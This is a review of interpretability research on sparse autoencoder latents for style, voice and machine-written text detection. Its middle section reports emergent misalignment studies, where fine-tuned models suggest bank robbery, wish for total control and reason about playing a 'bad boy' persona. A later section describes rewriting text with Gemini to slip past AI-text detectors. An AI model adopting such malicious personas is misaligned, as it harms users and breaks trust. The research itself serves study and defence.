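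They wrote 665 short prompts and labelled each with every category that applied. "The girl" counts as female, and "His wife" counts as marriage, female and male. They kept latents that fired on 5 to 150 prompts and reached an activation above 5. They matched each latent to the category whose prompts it ranked highest, measured by average precision.

| Layer | Selective latents | Mean average precision |
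|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.265 |
| 4 | 34 | 0.247 |
| 6 | 105 | 0.228 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.223 |
| 8 | 142 | 0.222 |

The best single latent, in layer 6, detected the male category with an average precision of 0.74. Marriage and family had the most latents, but these usually also responded to a second category. Mahran and Simbeck conclude that early layers have a few fairly pure detectors, while later layers have many that mix several themes.

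The averages are low. A random ranking scores roughly the share of prompts that belong to the category, which would be 0.18 if prompts had two of the eleven labels on average. Choosing the best of eleven categories for each latent also raises the score. The growth in later layers is partly an effect of the method. The later SAEs are larger. Reconstruction error also rose eightfold between layers 2 and 8 while the direction of the reconstructed vectors stayed about as accurate, which suggests that the model's activations grow with depth. More latents therefore pass the fixed threshold of 5 in later layers.

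Mahran and Simbeck also draw conclusions about the novels. Many latents linked marriage to wealth and society, and few linked it to love. They compare this with the period's view of marriage as an economic arrangement. But some links result from how the prompts are labeled. A latent that fires only on "wife" will seem to connect marriage with both women and men, because the prompt "His wife" has all three labels. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge the results depend on the prompts. Training the same model on different books and repeating the test would show which links come from these novels.

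All eleven categories concern theme, so the probes tested neither style nor coherence. The prompts are too short to have much style, and the novels, which come from similar authors and periods, differ little in style. Yet the small model clearly learned some style. Its sample output has a character who speaks "with a faint smile" and a reply introduced by "answered she", although the exchange makes no sense. Mahran and Simbeck note that the model reproduces the sentence structures, word choices and ironic tone of the period but loses coherence in longer passages.

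The same model could be used to test for style. A researcher could collect passages about marriage by Austen and by Eliot, find the latents that separate the two authors, and check whether those latents also separate them in passages about money. This would probably require new SAEs, because Mahran and Simbeck trained theirs on isolated sentences of at most 60 words, and Austen's irony and free indirect discourse often depend on what the narrator has already said about a character.

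### A model trained to write whole books

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, trained on about 6,000 public-domain books. The researchers, at the company Pageshift Entertainment, started from Ministral 3 14B, a base model without assistant training. They argue that assistant training suits fiction poorly because it discourages deception and ambiguity, which stories need. They report that their model beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality.

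Other language models wrote a detailed plan of each whole book, its chapters and its scenes. A new model learned to expand a short prompt into the plan and then into the book's original text. Zierstek and colleagues use SAE latents to examine how the trained model represents narrative structure, as part of checking whether it uses the plan as intended.

Format confounds any comparison of latents between plans and prose. The plans are mostly bullet points, each part of the sequence has its own header, and the researchers trained the model until it followed this template very closely. A latent that seems to represent planning could just be responding to bullet points or a header. Comparing scenes with other scenes avoids this problem.

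The training data would also be useful for finding style latents. Each scene is scored from 0 to 100 on seven properties, including action, dialogue, exposition and pacing. Each book also has a list of about 35 stylistic traits, such as tense, diction, punctuation and use of figurative language, written without names or plot details. A researcher could look for latents whose mean activation over a scene rises with its exposition score, then test them on books by authors left out of the search. But language models assigned all these scores and traits, so human readers would need to check a sample.

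### Latents for disreputable and sarcastic voices

A character's voice can affect a model's advice as well as its style. The evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

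Wang and colleagues used an SAE to find out what had changed inside the model:

1. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 64 latents active per token.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
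4. They adjusted the strength for each of these so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and selected the ten latents with the largest effects.

The table lists these ten latents. The numbers are their ranks in the second step.

| Latent | Label | What activates it | Some tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | quotes from morally questionable characters | killing, attackers |
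| 89 | Sarcastic advice | long passages of satirical bad advice | align, preferably |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | reports of sarcastic speech | fake, pretend |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic remarks by characters | magically, idiot |
| 340 | "What not to do" | sarcastic reversals of common sense | misuse, dishonest |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | fan fiction | punish, sinister |
| 401 | Fiction and narration | texts of mixed genres | liberated, rescued |
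| 249 | Understatement | stories that play events down | casually, harmless |
| 269 | Scathing review | snide reviews | pathetic, dreadful |
| 573 | First-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue | relish, embrace |

Most of these labels concern sarcasm or fiction, and none mentions code, cars or medicine. Many of the latents appear to be passage-level, and Wang and colleagues say that the tokens on which these latents fire have no obvious connection with their labels. Vocabulary projection would not have identified latent 89, since "align" and "preferably" don't suggest sarcasm.

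Latent 10 had the strongest effect. In web text, its top examples include a passage in which two German airmen joke about the houses they fired on during the war. In chatbot conversations, it activates on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent and prompted it to make one wish, the output was a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. They describe such answers as being in the style of a comically evil character.

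It is less clear whether the latent represents a voice or simply violent and offensive subject matter. Wang and colleagues' best evidence for a voice is a comparison of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a lawless character with jailbreaks that use other tricks. The latent's peak activation was higher on a random persona jailbreak than on a random jailbreak of the other kind 93% of the time. Both kinds try to obtain forbidden content, so content alone does not easily explain the difference. Length might explain some of it, because the judge counted a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if it described the character in detail. A direct test would compare the latent's activation on a villain's small talk with its activation on a sober news report of a massacre.

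### Why a fictional voice can affect conduct

A language model writes an assistant's reply the same way it continues any other text, by predicting the next token. Its training data contains both sincere advice columns and parodies, where readers expect suggestions such as robbing a bank. The question and layout can be identical in both, so the voice largely determines which answer is likely. Shifting the model's activations along a direction for voice can therefore change its advice.

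Wang and colleagues propose that the effects of narrow training spread through the many characters, including bad ones, that the model learned from its original training data. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the directions for characters who would give it, because this makes the training examples easier to predict. Those characters also lie, break the law and want power, so the model behaves like them on other subjects.

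Their steering results support the proposal. Adding latent 10 made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The first effect is probably overestimated, because they chose these ten latents from 1,000 for having the largest effects. The second result is a better check because it comes from different models.

They also tested the proposed cause directly by steering the original model with latent 10. This made every set of bad advice easier to predict and almost every set of good advice harder. The proposed cause depends on this effect, since training would not otherwise be expected to strengthen the latent.

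Alternatively, the models may have copied malice from their training examples, which GPT-4o wrote when asked to give incorrect answers. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which scored its answers but gave it no examples to copy. The model became misaligned when the scores favoured bad advice. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

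The style of the bad advice in the training data also affected which latents became more active. Models trained on absurd advice, such as never to see a doctor, had more activity on latent 55, for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more satirical answers. Models trained on advice with subtle technical errors had more activity on latent 249, for understatement. Steering with latent 10 produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with latent 31 did produce factual errors.

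The judge put obviously satirical answers in a separate category, but it had instructions not to do so for harmful answers, even if the model seemed to be joking. Some answers counted as misaligned may therefore be the model playing a comic villain. This matters for interpreting the latent, because a parody of evil is a different style from sincere malice, though the distinction may not matter to someone who follows the advice or for a model that can act on its own text.

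Latent 10 can also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the 44 test prompts at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activity also stayed above its original level in a model that Wang and colleagues had first trained on insecure code and then largely corrected with good health advice.

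However, this was an easy case, as they acknowledge. They already knew what the misconduct was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after brief training. When they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning examples, as if nobody knew about the misconduct, the four strongest latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd. Someone would have to notice them among many others and decide that a latent for sarcasm was a safety concern. Fine-tuning on data written by people barely activated latent 10, so the warning might also not appear for some kinds of harmful training.

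Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four models with public weights. They found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. In the strongest case, steering with a single latent made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Steering with single latents also returned misaligned models almost to their original behaviour. These results are good evidence that the pattern extends beyond GPT-4o and OpenAI's SAE.

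Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for likely sources of these latents, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This fits the idea that models learn such voices partly from fiction, but a document can match a latent without having helped to create it. A stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes these stories, then compare their latents and their responses to fine-tuning on bad advice.

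## The style of machine-written text

When a person and a language model review the same conference paper, answer the same medical question or continue the same story, the two texts share a topic and a genre. A latent that separates them must respond to something else, possibly style, so detecting machine-written text is a natural test of style latents. However, the texts may also differ in length, layout and how they were collected and cleaned, and any of these differences can help a detector as much as style does.

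### Single latents as detectors

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Gemma-2-2B and encoded the residual stream at every even layer with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 latents. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens in each text, then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on these sums to detect machine-written text. Their main data came from a COLING 2025 shared task and mixes human writing with the output of models ranging from T5 to GPT-4o. They tested the classifier on held-out texts like those in the training data and on two sets from other sources.

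On every set, a classifier that used the latents beat one that used the model's own activations. At layer 16, it also beat the best earlier system for this dataset. But the researchers summed the latents over tokens and averaged the activations. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the length of the text, so part of the lead may come from length.

Only 1% to 2% of the latents accounted for nearly all of the detection performance, and a few detected machine-written text well on their own. The table gives scores for three latents at layer 16, with a text classified as machine-written if the latent fires anywhere in it. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text.

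| Latent | Finance | Medicine | Reddit | WikiHow | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 4645 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 6587 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Length alone is unlikely to explain the highest scores. A latent that fired at random, at the same rate per token in every text, would fire in 98% of machine-written texts and 2% of human ones only if the machine-written texts were almost 200 times as long. Length could more easily explain the lower scores, since a split of 82% to 18% would require only about a ninefold difference.

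Latents 3608 and 4645 work across many domains but not across all generators. They do worse than guessing on text from older models such as Flan and T0. Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this to differences between model classes, but they also report that models based on T5 and T0 write much shorter texts than the others. If a latent rarely fires in such short texts, the rule labels nearly all of them human. Labelling every text human scores 0.33 on a balanced set, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

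Other latents specialise in text from particular model families. Latent 8264 detects text from GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models almost perfectly, and latent 14919 is among the best at detecting text from the Bloom family. This is a simple form of authorship attribution, although the researchers tested how well each latent distinguishes a generator's text from human text, rather than from other generators' text.

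### Two readings of the same latent

Kuznetsov and colleagues interpreted the best latents by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly and by steering Gemma with it. To steer, they added the decoder direction multiplied by the latent's largest recorded activation and by a factor between −4 and 4. GPT-4o then described how the steered outputs differed from the originals.

| Latent | Description from steering | Description from activating texts |
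|---|---|---|
| 3608 | complex sentences | odd numbers, brackets and scientific-looking words |
| 4645 | confident claims | long, lively stories with no clear point |
| 6587 | long introductions | numbered lists and other step-by-step text |
| 8264 | repeated ideas | wordy, obvious instructions |
| 14953 | formal, academic tone | advice such as "You should" |
| 1416 | philosophical or metaphorical passages | documents that have lost their formulas |

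The researchers' descriptions of latents often disagree with Neuronpedia's labels. The researchers describe latent 3608 as "complex sentences", while Neuronpedia's label concerns mathematical expressions. The text printed as an example of high activation is a list by the model Bloomz that degenerates into bare numbers up to 90, which seems closer to Neuronpedia's label. The researchers nevertheless treat that label as too specific.

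For latent 14953, the description based on activating texts fits the steered output better than GPT-4o's description does. When the researchers steered Gemma strongly with this latent, it wrote that the first person on the Moon was "an international organization that you should contact", which is misplaced advice and only incidentally formal.

Latent 1416 is the best latent for WikiHow, but its most strongly activating texts include a human-written Wikipedia article that lost its mathematical symbols during processing. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe missing symbols as an extreme case of unclear writing. A simpler explanation is that the latent responds to gaps and strange punctuation, which may reflect a text's source rather than how it was written.

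The steering descriptions have little independent support. The researchers told GPT-4o that a hidden feature had changed and asked for its function, which encourages an answer even when the change has no consistent effect. They report no comparison with random latents. Steering by a factor of 4 also pushes the model far beyond the latent's usual range. Their conclusion that long introductions, repetition and excessive synonyms distinguish the text of modern models may well be right, but confirming it would require counting these traits in human and machine texts.

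They did check for shortcuts such as text length and odd punctuation. To find latents sensitive to length, they compared the longest and shortest tenths of human texts in each large domain and kept only latents that ranked among the ten most affected in every one. At layer 16, this left two latents, neither of them among the main detectors. The rule is so strict that it could easily miss a latent moderately sensitive to length. A similar search for odd punctuation found that latents 8689 and 14919, among the best detectors of the GPT and Bloom families, respond strongly to ellipses of more than three dots.

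### A detector made of labelled latents

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* starts from a practical problem. Detectors can affect whether a student faces an accusation of cheating, yet the most accurate ones give no reasons. The researchers therefore built a detector from latents with readable labels:

1. Gemma-2-2B processes the text, and SAEs encode the residual stream at layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. The maximum activation of each latent becomes one number.
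2. A language model labels each latent, and the detector keeps only latents whose labels predict their activations with a correlation above a threshold, such as 0.7.
3. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty assigns weights to the remaining latents. The researchers chose the penalty so that about 30 to 100 weighted latents would be active in a typical document.

They compared three versions. The first uses the original Gemma Scope SAEs. The second trains those SAEs further on the detection texts but leaves Gemma unchanged. The third fine-tunes Gemma itself as a detector and then adapts the SAEs to the changed model.

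The baselines include gram2vec, which counts more than 930 features of grammar, punctuation and vocabulary, and the fine-tuned Gemma without SAEs. Binoculars and ReMoDetect are existing detectors used without further training. The table gives F1 as a percentage, with a label threshold of 0.7.

| Detector | Held-out texts like the training data | COLING, new set 1 | COLING, new set 2 | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
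| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| gram2vec | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Binoculars | 73.1 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| ReMoDetect | 65.1 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
| Original SAEs | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Adapted SAEs, unchanged Gemma | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Adapted SAEs, fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The fine-tuned model performs best on material similar to its training data but loses much of its advantage on other material. The adapted SAEs on the unchanged model beat all four baselines on the three new collections. These collections are only partly new, since arXiv, Wikipedia and question-and-answer texts occur in both the training and test data. On RAID, a separate benchmark, the last detector in the table has the highest F1. But if detectors may wrongly flag at most 5% of human-written texts, it catches 64.5% of machine texts, compared with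 84.4% for the adapted SAEs on the unchanged model, so F1 alone is not enough to compare them.

The first version is the most informative about representation because only its final set of weights was trained for detection. Gemma's residual stream must therefore have contained useful cues before any such training. A weighted sum of latents for filler phrases, punctuation and web addresses can separate human from machine text even if Gemma has no representation of machine authorship. The result therefore does not require the researchers' suggested explanation, that Gemma learned features of AI text during its original training.

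Fine-tuning seems to reduce the range of information in the residual stream. At layer 22, the SAE for the original model had about 74 active latents per token and left 14% of the variance unexplained on the COLING texts. After fine-tuning, the corresponding SAE had about seven and left 5% unexplained. The activations became easier to reconstruct, but the latents generalised less well to new texts. This would make sense if fine-tuning had removed information that wasn't needed for the training set.

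### New generators and paraphrased text

Peer reviews allow a cleaner comparison of generators. The researchers paired human reviews from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR with reviews by language models. They trained detectors on Llama 3.1 reviews and tested them on reviews by other models. The table shows the percentage of machine reviews the detectors caught while wrongly flagging 5% of human reviews.

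| Detector | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 85.4 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 33.9 |
| gram2vec | 85.5 | 99.3 | 70.9 | 79.1 |
| ReMoDetect | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Original SAEs | 97.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 89.5 |
| Adapted SAEs, unchanged Gemma | 99.6 | 100 | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| Adapted SAEs, fine-tuned Gemma | 62.7 | 96.2 | 43.1 | 30.0 |

Latents from the unchanged model transfer well, and they transfer better when the training reviews come from GPT-4o. But ReMoDetect does at least as well without being trained on any of these reviews. All the generators date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on text from current models.

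The researchers also tried to fool the detectors by having Gemini rewrite machine-written texts. When Gemini simply tried to make a text sound human, at most 8.7% of detected texts passed as human. A list of common machine habits to avoid raised this to between 5% and 31%. When Gemini instead received the detector's own evidence, including the labels and the passages where the latents fired, three rounds of editing got 20% to 97% of texts past the detector. (The main text gives a range of 60% to 100%, which doesn't match the full results.)

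The labels and highlighted passages help to locate what the detector uses. Gemini's results can't be attributed to them alone, because it also received the size of each latent's contribution and a target score, and had up to three attempts. Explanations that help an auditor can also help someone evade detection.

In a second test, Gemini removed one described feature at a time. On peer reviews, the change in the detector's score correlated at 0.69 to 0.81 with the change expected from deleting the latent. On the COLING texts, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.62, partly because many common latents respond to punctuation that is hard to remove without changing the text. This test supports the labels as explanations of the detector. It doesn't show whether these latents affect what Gemma writes, because the researchers deleted them from the detector's calculation, not from the residual stream.

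### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor pastes a text into an interface that shows the verdict and the latents that contributed most in each direction. For each latent, the interface lists its label, the label's quality score, its contribution and its number of occurrences in the human and machine training texts. It also highlights the tokens on which the latent fires.

In one printed example, the detector gives a Llama 3 text about a newborn's blood tests an 89% probability of being machine-written. A single latent contributes 2.10 of the total score of 2.14, and without it the probability would be about 51%. The latent's label describes phrases that AI models use when they decline personal questions, but this text contains no refusal, and the latent fires on ordinary wording such as "Please note that". An auditor could see that the verdict rests on this phrase and reasonably reject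 it, but an auditor who read only the label would get the wrong reason for the verdict.

Overly broad labels may be common. The researchers informally turned some labels into search patterns and compared them with the latents' activations. About half of the labels matched almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

Inspecting the latents also reveals shortcuts. The table lists some of the most influential latents for peer reviews, from the version with a fine-tuned Gemma, and the number of reviews in which each fires. The dataset has 106,413 human reviews.

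| What the label describes | Evidence for | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| Opening square brackets in lists | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | a person | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | a person | 59,993 | 1,133 |

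The last two are plausible marks of style, since people hedge and write in their own voice. The double colons probably reflect a model's default layout or the prompt it received. The researchers argue that a detector could legitimately use a formatting habit that is consistent across contexts, and that an auditor should decide case by case. That is reasonable for detection, but to support a claim about style, the habit should persist when the prompt and output format change.

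The COLING detectors have a more serious problem, which is that some of their strongest latents accurately detect where a text came from but have nothing to do with how people write. With the adapted SAEs on the unchanged Gemma, the strongest evidence for a human author is a latent labelled as firing on commas after a line break. Kuznetsov and colleagues had found such commas in many of the dataset's human texts and traced them to probable preprocessing errors. Another strong sign of a human author is a placeholder that replaced web addresses. With the original SAEs, the top evidence for a machine includes HTML code and software licences.

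### A check against Biber's dimensions

Biber's dimensions offer a check from outside interpretability, because linguists chose the grammatical features before these generators existed. Milička and colleagues gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and had them continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the rest of the human text. For each dimension $d$, the score is

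$$b_d = \frac{\text{mean}(v_{human} - v_{model})}{\text{SE}(v_{human} - v_{opening})}$$

Here $v_{human}$, $v_{model}$ and $v_{opening}$ are the scores of the human continuation, the model's continuation and the human opening. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two human parts, which allows for people also changing style within a text. On the first dimension, for example, the later parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the openings. A large $b_d$ doesn't necessarily mean a large change in style, because standard errors shrink as a corpus grows. With 500 texts, a score of 50 would correspond to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations.

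Most models differed from the human writers in similar ways. Their texts were more informational and less involved. They were also less abstract, which in Biber's scheme means they had fewer passives and linking words. Milička and colleagues also report a consistent shift towards explicit reference on the third dimension, but they reverse that dimension's labels, so the direction of the shift is uncertain. Narrative style and elaboration in real time changed little. Some combinations of model, prompt and settings imitated the human style very closely.

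Several latents agree well with the informational shift. Detectors treat first-person pronouns and contractions as evidence of a human author, and both mark the involved end of Biber's first dimension. The agreement is weaker elsewhere. Some latents that point to a machine respond to phrases such as "in conclusion", whereas machine texts in the benchmark seem to use fewer linking words overall. These findings are compatible because a latent pooled by its maximum can score high on a single closing phrase, while Biber's method counts every linking word. The benchmark's six dimensions include no counterpart to the latents for "seem", layout, repeated ideas or long introductions.

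The gram2vec results support the same conclusion. Gram2vec counts much more than Biber's 67 features, yet the adapted SAEs on the unchanged Gemma beat it by 18 to 21 points of F1 on the new collections. Using decision trees to combine the counts closed almost half of the gap on RAID, but little or none of it on the two new COLING sets. The latents therefore carry information that grammatical counts miss, but the comma and web address latents show that not all of it concerns style. Scoring the same texts with both latents and grammatical counts would help identify which latents track style. A latent that tracks involved style should rise with a text's score on Biber's first dimension within the human texts and within the machine texts, not just differ between the two groups.

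### BehaviorBox

The detection studies compare text written by models with text written by people. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead compares how well two models predict existing text. It looks for kinds of words or punctuation in context that one model predicts better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were" or an exclamation mark after an emotional statement.

For each word, the researchers take a 768-number embedding from Longformer, a separate language model, and append the probabilities that the two compared models assign to the word, making a vector of 770 numbers. The two probabilities would otherwise have little effect on the reconstruction error, so they scale them up to 70% of the vector's magnitude. They then train an SAE with 3,000 latents, an average of 50 of them active per word, on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and other texts.

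A latent counts as a difference between the models only if the words that activate it most have a median difference in probability above 0.1 or a median ratio above about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups that meet either threshold, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

They applied this to the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. The larger models were better at predicting unusual styles, such as archaic spelling and vernacular speech. Models trained for chat did better on some kinds of dialogue but worse on the texts as a whole. Chat training raised the per-word perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 9.9 to 13.9.

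These latents describe texts rather than either model's residual stream, because the SAE receives only Longformer's representation of the context and each model's final probability. A latent for archaic spelling shows where the larger model predicts better, but that model might do so with a single direction for archaic style or with thousands of memorised spellings. Researchers also cannot use the latent to steer either model, because its decoder direction belongs to the constructed space of 770 numbers.

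The detection studies have a milder version of this limit. Their latents do come from a residual stream, but it is Gemma's, and Gemma did not write the text. Finding a Gemma latent for words GPT-4o uses unusually often doesn't show how GPT-4o represents its own style. Showing that would require an SAE trained on GPT-4o's activations while it generates text.

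## What style latents show about the residual stream

The most precise latent in the slang study fires on 24% of slang tokens and on almost nothing else. The model may have one direction for slang that the SAE only partly captured, or it may spread the information over many directions. The list of latents alone isn't enough to tell which is true, because it describes the residual stream in terms of one particular dictionary.

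### One direction or many

A ReLU latent is active wherever $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. This limits which properties a single latent can represent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of data points and ask how well the sets an SAE produces match it. They define three increasingly strong senses of learning a concept (detection, separation and approximation) and derive conditions under which one latent is enough or a group is necessary.

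If formality runs along a straight line in the residual stream, from text messages to statutes, a single latent can fire on everything above a certain level of formality. It can't fire only on newspaper prose, which lies in the middle, because that would take both a lower and an upper cut-off, and a latent has only one.

If the line is curved, the SAE can also cover it with latents that each fire on only part of the curve. Let the vector be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ rising from 0 degrees for text messages to 90 degrees for statutes. A latent whose encoder weights point at 45 degrees, with a bias of −0.95, fires only between about 27 and 63 degrees, and similar latents pointing at other angles can cover the rest of the arc. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), SAEs in practice tile a curved structure with many local, partly redundant latents,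 and the shape is hard to see from any one of them.

Steering single latents changed GPT-4o's behavior, which shows that a push along one direction can be enough to produce a voice, but the model may normally represent that voice elsewhere. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that can be applied to formality. Suppose a direction is the sum of two parts, $u$ and $v$. Formal text raises $u$, but no later layer uses it. Ordinary text never changes $v$, but later layers would respond if it changed. A latent along this direction would activate on formal text because of $u$, and steering with it could make the output formal because of $v$. It would pass both a detection test and a steering test, even though the model normally produces formal prose in another way. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore accept a controlled edit as evidence about the edit, but ask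 for further evidence before drawing conclusions about the unedited model.

### A model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius

Fine-tuning lets a researcher compare a model before and after it learns a style. Blackwell's newsletter post *The Pattern Holds* describes a 28-layer model fine-tuned with LoRA on the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. If the model stored the new voice in a few new directions, latents active only after fine-tuning should have accounted for most of the effect.

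Latents specific to the fine-tuned model accounted for little of the change from fine-tuning. At layer 22, only 15 of the 286 active latents were specific to that model. Blackwell tested them by patching, which means swapping a latent's activation in or out and measuring the effect, and 13 of the 15 had almost no effect. Most of the change came from latents that both models used at different strengths. At layer 16, four of six specific latents had some effect, peaking at 0.207 on Blackwell's scale. Patching a group of 81 shared latents had a peak effect of 1.449, about seven times as large.

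This comparison favours groups, since patching 81 latents changes the vector far more than patching one. The group's effect averages about 0.018 per latent, less than a tenth of the best single latent's effect. Random groups of 81 shared latents would be a fairer baseline.

Blackwell formed the groups by clustering latents that tend to be active together, but the groups are poorly separated. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.098 at layer 16 and 0.119 at layer 22. The largest group at layer 16 fires on passages about death and impermanence, and another fires on practical ethics and figures such as Cato, which are topics rather than features of style. The model learned Marcus's subjects and his style from the same text, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the reweighting helped it reproduce. Fine-tuning a second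 model on the same ideas in plain modern prose would help separate the two.

The SAEs also had very little training data. Blackwell's SAE for Marcus had about 6.5 latents per training vector. With that many latents, an SAE can fit several to each passage, and those latents may describe the passages rather than the model.

Counting the latents exclusive to one model can also mislead. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, studies crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. It reports preliminary evidence that latents exclusive to one model tend to be dense and to mix unrelated meanings, so a model with few of them may still have learned many new things. Prasanth (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, isolates the change more directly by subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. If the base model's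 latents could reconstruct these differences, that would support Blackwell's account.

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment also found that fine-tuning strengthened existing latents. But its SAE was trained on the base model, so it was unlikely to reveal a direction that fine-tuning had created.

### The effect of dictionary size

If the latents were the model's own units, SAEs of different sizes should learn the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further.

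Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one for the same layer. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, that latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, both SAEs already represented the same information, and the stitched SAE counts it twice. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

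Larger SAEs contained some latents that closely matched those in smaller SAEs and some that did not. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.29 in the larger SAE and by 0.59 in the smaller one, so the smaller SAE did not capture something about the phrase. Similarly, failing to find a latent for sonnets in a dictionary of 16,000 is weak evidence that the model does not represent sonnets.

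Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to test whether latents can be divided. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby included a part for words that start with R. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

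The meta-SAE's parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Because the meta-SAE is itself an SAE, its parts presumably also depend on its size. The experiment shows that many latents divide into interpretable parts, but not that the model uses those parts. The method could still help style research. For example, a latent for Victorian love letters might divide into parts for period, topic and genre, revealing a mixture that would be easy to miss in the latent's top passages.

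### The effect of the random seed

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

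Most latents failed this test. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) later tried to make SAEs more stable by penalizing the squares of their weights.

| Study | SAE | Seeds compared | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131K latents | 2 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32K latents | 2 | 42% |
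| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16K latents | 3 | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | the same, with the weight penalty | 3 | about 35% of live latents |

The two studies used different layers, models and numbers of seeds, so the first two rows are not comparable with the last two.

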